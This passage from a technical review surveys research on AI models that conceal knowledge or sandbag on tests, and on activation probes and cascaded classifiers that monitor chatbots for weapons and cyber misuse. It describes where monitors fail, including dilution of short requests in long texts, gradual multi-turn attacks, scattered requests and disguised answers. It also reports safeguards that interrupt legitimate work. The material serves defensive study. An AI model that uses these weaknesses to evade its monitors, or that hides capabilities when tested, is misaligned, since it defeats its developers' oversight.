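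The researchers tried to get truthful answers using instructions to be honest, examples of truthful answers on other subjects, different ways of starting the model's text, changes to its activations and further training. No method eliminated false answers. Qwen3-32B normally scored 42.8 for honesty, and 36.6% of its answers contradicted at least one fact. With 16 truthful examples in the prompt, its score rose to 66.1 and that share fell to 20.7%. When the model continued a plain document instead of replying as a chatbot, it scored 62.9 and the share was 16.9%. The same approach raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger censored model, from 15.3 to 82.6.

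For the smaller Qwen3 model, the best method was fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. This raised the share of facts that the model conveyed over ten answers to each question from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning data did not contain those facts, so they must have been in the weights already. Deeb and Roger's retraining test relies on the same reasoning.

These methods may work by disrupting concealment more than by making the model honest. Qwen3 also became more truthful when it was given examples of ordinary conversation or fine-tuned on a standard set of chat examples. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the models' censorship training may be weak. If so, the same methods might not work on a model that had learned to hide its knowledge more thoroughly.

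### Asking a model to judge its own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could spot their own falsehoods. In one method, classification, they showed the model its answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. In the other, confession, they asked the model whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased. They compared both methods with a probe and with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

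The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful answers that the method flags and the share of truthful answers that it does not flag. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

| Method | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| Classification by the censored model | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| Confession by the censored model | 75.3 | 34.4 |
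| Probe | 71.3 | 82.7 |

When its answers were presented as coming from elsewhere, the larger model flagged 80.9% of its untruthful ones and wrongly flagged 8.3% of its truthful ones. A model without the relevant knowledge would have little basis for telling these answers apart, so the result is further evidence that the model has that knowledge. Asking for a confession was less reliable, since the smaller model admitted to inaccuracy after 51.6% of its truthful answers but only 20.5% of its untruthful ones.

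The researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, which made the task easier than judging every answer. The averages also hide the probe's high false positive rate on censored subjects. Casademunt and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat, but it flagged 43% of the larger model's truthful answers on those subjects. A false positive rate measured on everyday conversation can therefore be far too low for the sensitive conversations that a monitor is meant to check.

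They also looked at sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in activation space, found by a trained decomposition, that each tend to respond to a single concept. Most of the features they examined only reflected words already in the text and gave no information about the hidden facts.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to hazardous knowledge. The Qwen3 models often conceal facts by stating something false, which a lie detector can check, but a chatbot that declines to discuss a virus makes no claim about it to check.

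### Equal refusals, different internal access

To study what refusals may hide, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, created pairs of models that refuse equally often but were trained differently. They used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy of each received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other was first trained on 1,000 harmful answers and then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

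DANGERLENS translates activations into words while the model is refusing. It estimates how a middle layer's activations would affect the output and lists the 20 tokens they promote most. Another language model, which is not told which copy it is judging, decides whether each token is relevant to the request. It then decides whether the token names a harmful goal or a means of achieving one, rather than naming a protective measure or showing that the model has recognised the danger. Yang and colleagues count the goals and means at four points in each reply and average the counts over layers from 45% to 90% of the way through the network.

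On average, the copies with a harmful history had more such tokens at all three sizes. The largest difference, in the 4-billion-parameter model, was 0.106 tokens per list of 20, or roughly one extra token in every nine lists. But at the largest size, the copy with a harmful history had fewer tokens related to cyber abuse than the other copy. When Yang and colleagues used a simpler translation method in one run, the difference disappeared in the smallest model.

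It is also hard to tell from a single word how the model is using it. In one example, the tokens included "phishing" while the model refused a request, and after further harmful training the model used the word in an unsafe answer. But a model could also represent phishing because it recognises the scam it is about to refuse to help with. People who checked the relevance judgments agreed with the judge on 107 of the 110 tokens it had marked as concrete hazards, but they did not check whether the judge had distinguished a means of attack from recognition of one. Words like "phishing" are also far less specific than the hazardous knowledge that WMDP is meant to stand in for.

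Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned both copies on the same harmful examples. After 200 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model complied with 44.8% of harmful requests if it had a harmful history and 32.9% if it did not. The difference was about 7 percentage points for the smallest model and 4 for the largest, whose results varied by more than 4 points between training runs. After 800 examples, the gap had closed for the 4-billion-parameter model but remained for the other two.

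The earlier harmful training could have caused both differences separately, so they don't establish that internal access predicts later behaviour. The 4-billion-parameter model had the largest difference on both measures, but three model sizes are too few to show a relationship. Yang and colleagues describe a more direct test, which compares the internal and behavioural differences across categories of harm, but do not report its outcome.

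### Sandbagging checks on frontier models

The most worrying case is a model that underperforms on its own initiative, for example because a high score on a weapons test would lead its developer to add restrictions. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several checks for this. Anthropic ran some tests on a version without the usual safeguards to rule out ordinary refusals, as it later did with Mythos 5.1. It also had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search 1,000 random transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that the tested model was considering either. A researcher checked Sonnet 4.5's assessments of the transcripts it flagged, and Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

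Reading transcripts works best if a sandbagging model writes down what it is doing. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) replaced the written reasoning of sandbagging models with reasoning from a control run. In nearly every case, the original reasoning mentioned the sandbagging, and replacing it restored the correct answer. However, these models sandbagged because of their prompts, and a model that did so for its own reasons might mention it less often. In another test, Anthropic instructed models to carry out a secret side task. Opus 4.6 referred to the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

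Anthropic also looked for scores that fell during training, which could happen if a model learned to sandbag partway through. It compared successive versions of Opus 4.6 on about 200 tasks and found marked drops on eight. Refusals explained three, and Anthropic had specific explanations for three more. The remaining two, both from tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had no clear explanation, though Anthropic suspects harmless variation. This check would miss a model that underperformed from the start. Anthropic accepts that subtle sandbagging could escape its checks, but thinks current models would probably sometimes reveal their intentions.

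### Suppressing awareness of the test

A model can only sandbag selectively if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness in Opus 4.6 to see whether biology scores rose.

Anthropic found the relevant directions in activation space by recording the model's activations on pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the model as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other described it as having a conversation with a user. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's gave a direction for evaluation awareness. Anthropic then pushed the model's activations the opposite way, about as hard as it could without noticeably degrading the model's writing. As a control, it used directions from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such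 as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

Anthropic tested knowledge with two multiple-choice tasks from LAB-Bench, a practical biology benchmark, one on understanding laboratory protocols and one on molecular cloning. Suppressing evaluation awareness had no significant effect on either score. Suppressing directions linked to refusal, which might have revealed any knowledge the model withheld because a question seemed dangerous, also had no significant effect.

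The result is evidence against sandbagging on these two tasks, because a model that was holding back after recognising a test should have done better once that recognition was weaker. The suppression was strong enough to affect behaviour elsewhere, since suppressing one of the same directions in simulated conversations made Opus 4.6 moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse. But it did not remove evaluation awareness completely. In a separate blackmail scenario, the model almost stopped saying that it suspected a test, yet a tool that describes activations in words still found signs of unspoken suspicion fairly often.

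LAB-Bench also covers ordinary laboratory work, so the model may have had no reason to hide what it knew. Anthropic says these tasks are separate from its dangerous-capability tests. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview again includes sections on sandbagging and on suppressing evaluation awareness.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of motive that holds the model's knowledge nearly constant. The model answers harmless questions, then sees the same questions with a note labelling them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The researchers also train the model on invented documents that support this claim, and they count only the questions it answered correctly without the note. Ignorance could then explain a lower score only where the first answer was a lucky guess. Such a test can show that a model is willing to sandbag when it believes it is being tested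 for dangerous abilities, but not whether it sandbagged on a real weapons exam.

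## Monitors that read activations and text during use

A monitor on a live service has to assess whatever users send, often while the model is still writing, whereas a developer testing a model before release can choose the questions and take time over the results. Checking every conversation with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Developers therefore run a test that needs little compute on all traffic, and use more compute-intensive tests only on what the first one flags.

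Suppose a user pastes the source code of a large program into a chatbot and, between two of the files, asks for help breaking into a company's server. As the chatbot processes the text, a probe scores each token based on the chatbot's activations at that token. The monitor pools these scores into one for the whole conversation. If that score is low, the chatbot answers as usual. Otherwise, a second language model reads the text, and the service may block the answer and send the conversation to a human reviewer.

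### Scoring each token

A linear probe converts the activations x for one token into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its learned weight in w. The learned constant b shifts every score by the same amount. The sum w·x + b is called the logit and can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 4 becomes 98% and −1 becomes 27%.

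Probes need little extra computation because the chatbot has already computed x to write its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the amount for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. With 46 layers of 4,096 activations, that makes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists the same model as having 62 layers of 5,376 activations, which would raise the estimate to about 667,000 operations, still less than a ten-thousandth of the classifier's total.

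### Pooling the scores

The choice of pooling method matters most when a short request sits inside a long text. In an invented example, harmless tokens have a logit of −1, the 20 consecutive tokens of a hazardous request have a logit of 4, and the monitor flags any pooled score above 0. The last column of the table shows a harmless text in which a single token has a logit of 4.

| Pooling method | Pooled score | Request in 10,000 tokens | Request in 100,000 tokens | One stray token in 10,000 |
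|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ zₜ | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | largest zₜ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rolling mean | largest average over 10 consecutive tokens | 4 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Softmax weighting | Σ e^(zₜ)·zₜ / Σ e^(zₜ) | 0.15 | −0.86 | −0.93 |

The mean score misses the hazardous request at both 10,000 and 100,000 tokens because harmless tokens vastly outnumber hazardous ones. The maximum catches it at any length, but a single harmless token with a high score triggers a false alarm, and longer texts contain more such tokens. A rolling mean smooths out isolated spikes but can miss a request much shorter than its window. Softmax weighting gives high-scoring tokens more influence, which is enough to catch the request among 10,000 tokens, but among 100,000 the combined weight of the harmless tokens is too large.

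Attention pooling also takes a weighted average, but it learns the weights separately from the scores:

pooled score = Σ aₜ·(v·xₜ), where aₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / Σ e^(q·xₛ)

The learned list v determines each token's hazard score, and the learned list q determines its weight. The weighting lets a probe take account of context, though sometimes wrongly. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" had a high hazard score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. The sum in the denominator covers all the tokens, so the weights always add up to 1 and a very long text can dilute a short request, as with softmax weighting.

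### Short texts and long ones

McKenzie and colleagues compared these pooling methods on "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output or actions could have serious real-world consequences. This category is broader than hazardous knowledge and includes requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes examples, and trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for those examples at layer 31 of 80. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical transcripts, posts about mental health and prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

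Mean, softmax and attention pooling worked best, and the leading probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. Scoring only the last token worked poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its words, which the maximum and the rolling mean largely ignore. Single words could still cause their probes to make mistakes. One probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency". Putting a harmful request after a harmless one about planning a holiday could also lower the score.

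GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o classifies high stakes, although human checks largely agreed with its labels. No text was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much longer texts, on which the mean performed worst. They trained probes to detect requests for cyber attacks from the middle-layer activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and conversations with several turns. The tests added prompts padded with software code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Another test used conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns.

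For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They also used that data to choose the threshold, counting a false alarm on an ordinary harmless prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The table compares some of the results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as a classifier that reads the text.

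| Classifier | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Gradual attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
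| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 |

The mean and attention probes detected short attacks tolerably well but missed nearly all the long ones, as we would expect from the dilution in the invented example. Methods based on a maximum raised too many false alarms. The probe that took the highest moving average caught almost every long attack, but it also flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. MultiMax, which applies several learned scoring rules and adds up the highest token score from each, also raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

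Kramár and colleagues chose the fifth design for further work. It calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the rest of a long text cannot dilute a short request. Training the ordinary attention probe on long texts also reduced the share of long attacks it missed, from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

No design was best on every test. The chosen probe missed about twice as many gradual attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, perhaps because no single ten-token window shows where such a conversation is heading. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

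### Judging an answer while the model writes it

Kramár and colleagues' probes read only the user's side of a conversation. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, also monitor the model's answer as it is written, so they can stop the answer partway through. They monitor for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

This makes training harder, because each label describes a whole exchange while the probe has to produce a score at every token. For example, two training conversations might open with the same question about how vaccines work, but only one goes on to ask about a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% for the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

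Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. The first, logit smoothing, replaces each logit with the average of the latest 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

One odd token then has little effect on its own. The second change is to the loss, the penalty that training minimises. If Lₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token t, the loss for the whole exchange is

loss = Σ wₜ·Lₜ, where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ)

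The tokens that the probe scores as most harmful therefore dominate the loss. In a harmful conversation, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score without adding much to the loss, as long as it gives a high score later. In a harmless conversation, any high score receives a large weight and a large penalty. This weighting suits a monitor that can cut off an answer after a single alarm. During use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average. It blends each new logit with the previous average, so the system stores only one number.

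To compare monitors fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold to refuse the highest-scoring 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. They then tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons.

A probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks, nearly matching a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model. The probe did worse when it read fewer layers. Of the training variants, the one with neither smoothing nor the weighted loss did worst. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The 0.1% setting could not prevent this, because most conversations in a general collection have nothing to do with laboratory science.

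### Passing doubtful cases to a larger classifier

Anthropic's earlier system used one text classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers found that they could scatter a request across a long prompt, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Two attacks of this kind also made the model less accurate, reducing Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference between the two suggests that someone could find a trick that reduces accuracy less.

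Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they put cheaper classifiers in front of it. In the final version, a linear probe watches every exchange and passes those above a threshold to a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

z = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier)

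If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the answer would continue even though the probe's score is positive.

Anthropic paid people to attack each version, using eight questions about weapons. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

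| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost (%) | Production queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

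The savings are large and easy to measure, though some came from newer models and better engineering. The evidence that the final version is also the most robust is weaker. At the exchange classifier's rate, testers would have found about two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one in the final version could easily be luck. The questions and the payments also changed between rounds. No attack on the final version got answers to all eight questions in the required detail. The same was true of the third system during its paid testing, but experts outside that programme later found attacks that did.

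Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the first published version of Anthropic's classifiers. The improvement is much smaller when compared with their own version of that older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

The other two studies used different rules for passing cases from the probe to a language model. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. The probe decided alone when its score was very low or very high, and a language model judged the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the cases closest to the probe's median score and averaged the two verdicts. The combination usually outperformed both the probe and the language model alone, even when the language model was the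 weaker of the two, but it did not outperform their strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B.

A weaker second classifier can only help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes when they compared how their monitors ranked the same attacks. The probe's ranking agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all three had learned from the same kind of data.

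### False alarms when hazards are rare

When hazards are rare, most flags from a single monitor are false alarms, but a second stage can remove many of them. Take an invented service with 10 million conversations, of which 100 are hazardous. The first stage has 95% recall, meaning that it catches 95% of the hazardous ones, and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 hazardous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

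95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Now add a second stage with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, whose mistakes are independent of the first stage's. It keeps about 90 of the 95 hazardous conversations and 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones, so precision rises to

90 / (90 + 100) ≈ 47%

A small team could read the remaining 190 conversations. Recall is slightly lower, since the two stages together catch 90 of the original 100.

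The improvement depends heavily on the two stages making independent mistakes. The harmless conversations that reach the second stage already looked suspicious, such as a virologist's questions about her own work. If the second stage wrongly flags 20% of these instead of 1%, it keeps 2,000 of them and precision falls to about 4%. A developer therefore has to measure the second stage's false positive rate on the cases that the first stage passes on. The rate measured on ordinary traffic can be a large underestimate, as it was for Casademunt and colleagues' probe on censored subjects.

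McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, and the best language model they tested caught 55%. On the invented service, the probe would raise 43 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models they tested could be used alone if each flag directly affected a user. A probe used as a first filter can have a much lower threshold, because a false alarm then uses only some extra computing.

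In December 2025, Anthropic tested the monitor on real traffic by running it alongside the service. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the next stage, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, 10 million queries would lead to 550,000 being sent on and 5,000 being marked for refusal. If only 100 of the 10 million were hazardous, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the refusals were correct.

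### What developers have put into service

Cunningham and colleagues say their final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against weapons-related misuse. Anthropic's more recent safeguards for cyber requests to Claude Fable 5.1 also run a probe first and a language model second. Kramár and colleagues report that the probe research at Google led the company to deploy probes against cyber misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They do not say which design Google chose or how often the probes flag a request.

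OpenAI began with monitors that read text. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described monitors for suspicious biological activity on every product that used its most advanced models. If an answer looks unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, and people examine the case when necessary. OpenAI may then suspend the account and, in extreme cases, notify the police. Cunningham and colleagues quote a later OpenAI description of the first tier of monitoring as a fast classifier that determines whether the content relates to biology. Because this tier detects only the subject, later stages have to distinguish a student's question from a dangerous one.

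In July 2026, OpenAI added monitors that read activations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they cover sensitive subjects in two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, says the answer pauses while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI also scans the text of certain conversations in real time and looks for patterns across several conversations. Looking across conversations could reveal someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, which a monitor that reads one conversation at a time would miss.

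OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. The increase may come from better detection, a lower threshold for blocking, or both. OpenAI calls the approach conservative and acknowledges that it inconveniences harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

For its next model, Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring of high-risk users to more of their past activity and made the model refuse a wider range of their cyber requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop it if it appears to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to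 review a paused action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

These statements explain how the layers fit together, but none includes both the recall and the false positive rate of a deployed monitor, so outsiders cannot repeat the precision calculation with real figures.

### When the model changes

A probe is trained for one particular set of weights, but developers keep changing those weights after release, which can make the probe less accurate without any outward sign. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in up to 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes.

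Duan trained probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. He tested probes at six layers and trained each one five times, which gave 2,520 combinations of probe and update. He counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. Only 1.9% of the probes had a large drop after quantization, and none failed. The other updates used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. After LoRA, 43% of the probes had a large drop and 14% failed. Fine-tuning a model that was already quantized caused large drops in 54% of the probes.

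The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for unsafe prompts. This may be partly because two of the updates trained the models to remove personal information from text, which probably changed the activations those probes read.

AUROC understates some of the damage. For the probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median fall in recall at a 1% false positive rate was 10 percentage points. A developer who checked only AUROC after an update could miss a substantial loss at the threshold the service uses.

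In most cases, the information was still in the activations but had moved. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Suppose, for example, that harmful prompts originally produce activations of (3, 1) and harmless ones produce (0, 1), and that the probe reads only the first number. After an update, harmful prompts produce (1, 3) and harmless ones produce (1, 0). The first number is now 1 in both cases, so the old probe cannot tell them apart, but a new probe could do so using the second number.

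Swapping the two numbers would make the old probe work again. Duan's repair does something similar with real activations. It runs the original and updated models on the same prompts, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the unchanged probe to the result. The prompts don't need to be labelled as harmful or harmless. In a separate test of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them by a fairly lenient standard, recovering at least half of the lost AUROC.

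Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and running quicker checks after quantization. He also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update. It ranked the probes better than simple averages did in three of four tests, so it could help a developer decide which to check first. If a company lets customers fine-tune its models, though, each customised version may need its own check and repair.

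The results come from two models much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and none of the probes were designed specifically to detect biology or cyber attacks. Duan also did not test unlearning, which could be particularly difficult for probes because RMU is designed to change the activations for hazardous text, and a probe for hazardous requests relies on those activations.

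## Whether a monitor detects the use of knowledge or only the subject

Suppose a developer trains a probe to distinguish hazardous virology requests from ordinary conversations. When the probe later gives a high score, the text may simply be about virology, the model may have recognised a hazard, or hazardous knowledge may be shaping the answer. All three tend to occur together in the training examples, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of them the probe detects.

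A probe that detects only the subject would give the student's question about soap and norovirus a high score with or without the lecture notes, even though the chatbot can rely on its stored knowledge far more in one case than in the other.

### Probing a model that never learned the subject

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models from scratch while keeping medicine out of what the models learned. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They filtered single tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had dropped whole documents. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text, and the strictest version of the filter replaced each one with a placeholder. A milder version left the medical tokens in the text as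 context but did not train the model to predict them.

The filtering worked well. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtered models of that size scored near chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford then trained a linear probe on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from all others. The probes on filtered models were only slightly worse than those on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models got larger. So a model can be almost useless at medicine while its activations still clearly show whether a text is medical.

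If the probe detected the use of medical knowledge, its signal should have largely disappeared in models that had none, but it did not. A high score from a subject probe is therefore no evidence that the model used its knowledge of the subject. The probe can still be a good first filter, since a model seldom needs virology in a conversation unrelated to viruses.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models' activations distinguish tokens the models trained on from tokens they did not. The word "catheter" can be unfamiliar to a model whether or not it has learned what a catheter does. To test this explanation, they trained probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, since the two subjects should be equally unfamiliar. Filtering made this much harder, as the explanation predicts. But the classifier used for filtering was imperfect, so the filtered models probably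 learned a little medicine from tokens it missed.

### Detectors that ignore the rule

Whether a request is hazardous often depends on the relation between its parts, such as what the user wants and what the user may do. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested whether detectors pick up this kind of relation. It used legal compliance, where the correct verdict depends on both a written rule and a scenario. For example, keeping personal data for 400 days breaks a rule that requires deletion within 90.

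Their own detector subtracts the average activations for violations from the average for compliant texts, and scores new texts along the resulting direction. They tested it on cases from 20 areas of regulation, using Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. They then changed the text in several ways and refitted the detector each time.

| Text given to the detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
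| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a shuffled rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another area | 0.955 |
| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

Removing the rule made no difference, so the detector must have been responding to whether the scenario sounded like a violation. Surface cues were enough to detect that well. A direction fitted to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones had a mean AUROC of 0.914 on the same cases, and a classifier that used only the words in the text had 0.896.

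These cases couldn't show whether a detector can use a rule, because the answer can almost be worked out from the scenario alone. Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sets of cases, each pairing two rules with the same two scenarios in every combination. The table shows an invented example.

| Rule | Records kept for 400 days | Records kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records for at most 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
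| Keep records for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict, so neither alone predicts the verdict. The word-based classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the original detector had between 0.50 and 0.54 on three models. Even the best probe trained directly on the crossed cases reached only 0.67.

Two widely used safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, also did no better than guessing, though this is less surprising because they judge text against fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule. A third system, Latent Policy Guard, does receive the rule, but its AUROC was only 0.535. In a separate test, it correctly identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the conduct.

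A monitor for hazardous knowledge could identify the dangerous passage in a conversation and still reach a verdict that does not depend on that passage.

The task was solvable when a language model could reason in writing before giving its verdict. Its AUROC was then 0.849, compared with 0.507 when it had to answer in one token. With reasoning, it got all four verdicts right in 74% of sets, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. This comparison used one prompt and a sample of 40 sets, and the written reasoning took more computing, so it doesn't establish that reasoning is the only solution. But it suggests that a detector that uses little computing will get some cases wrong that a slower one can get right.

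### How much the original activations add

The compliance study labels its cases by what the text describes, whereas Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, labelled theirs by whether a hint changed the model's answer. They asked models to choose between two answers, with and without a hint from the user. Most of the questions were anecdotes in which the model had to decide whether the writer had behaved badly. Among the cases where the model gave the hinted answer, the label was positive if it had answered differently without the hint. A positive label therefore means that the model used the hint in the same counterfactual sense in which a model uses knowledge.

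Their monitor is a small set of additional weights that switches on after the conversation ends. It has access to the activations from the whole conversation and answers a question about whether the hint changed the outcome. To check that such a monitor could detect something absent from the text, the researchers either added a random vector to a model's activations or subtracted it, and the monitor learned to tell which they had done.

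They then trained other monitors to predict the same labels from the target model's activations on an altered copy of the conversation, rather than from the activations that had produced the answer. One copy paraphrased the user's text. Another put the whole exchange, word for word, into a single message. A third kept the exchange as it was but added an instruction at the start saying it was a replay. The table gives AUROC for each version and for a simple baseline based on how strongly the model had preferred the hinted answer.

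| Information used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference for the hinted answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Activations on a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Activations on a single-message copy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Activations on a labelled replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

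The original activations gave the best result for every model, but they improved on the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. A monitor could therefore get most of the information it needed from the same model's activations on a copy of the text. It might have learned, for instance, which kinds of anecdote leave a model undecided and easy to sway. Oldfield and colleagues also cite an experiment in which probes predicted fairly well whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only the model's activations on a description of the people and things in the question.

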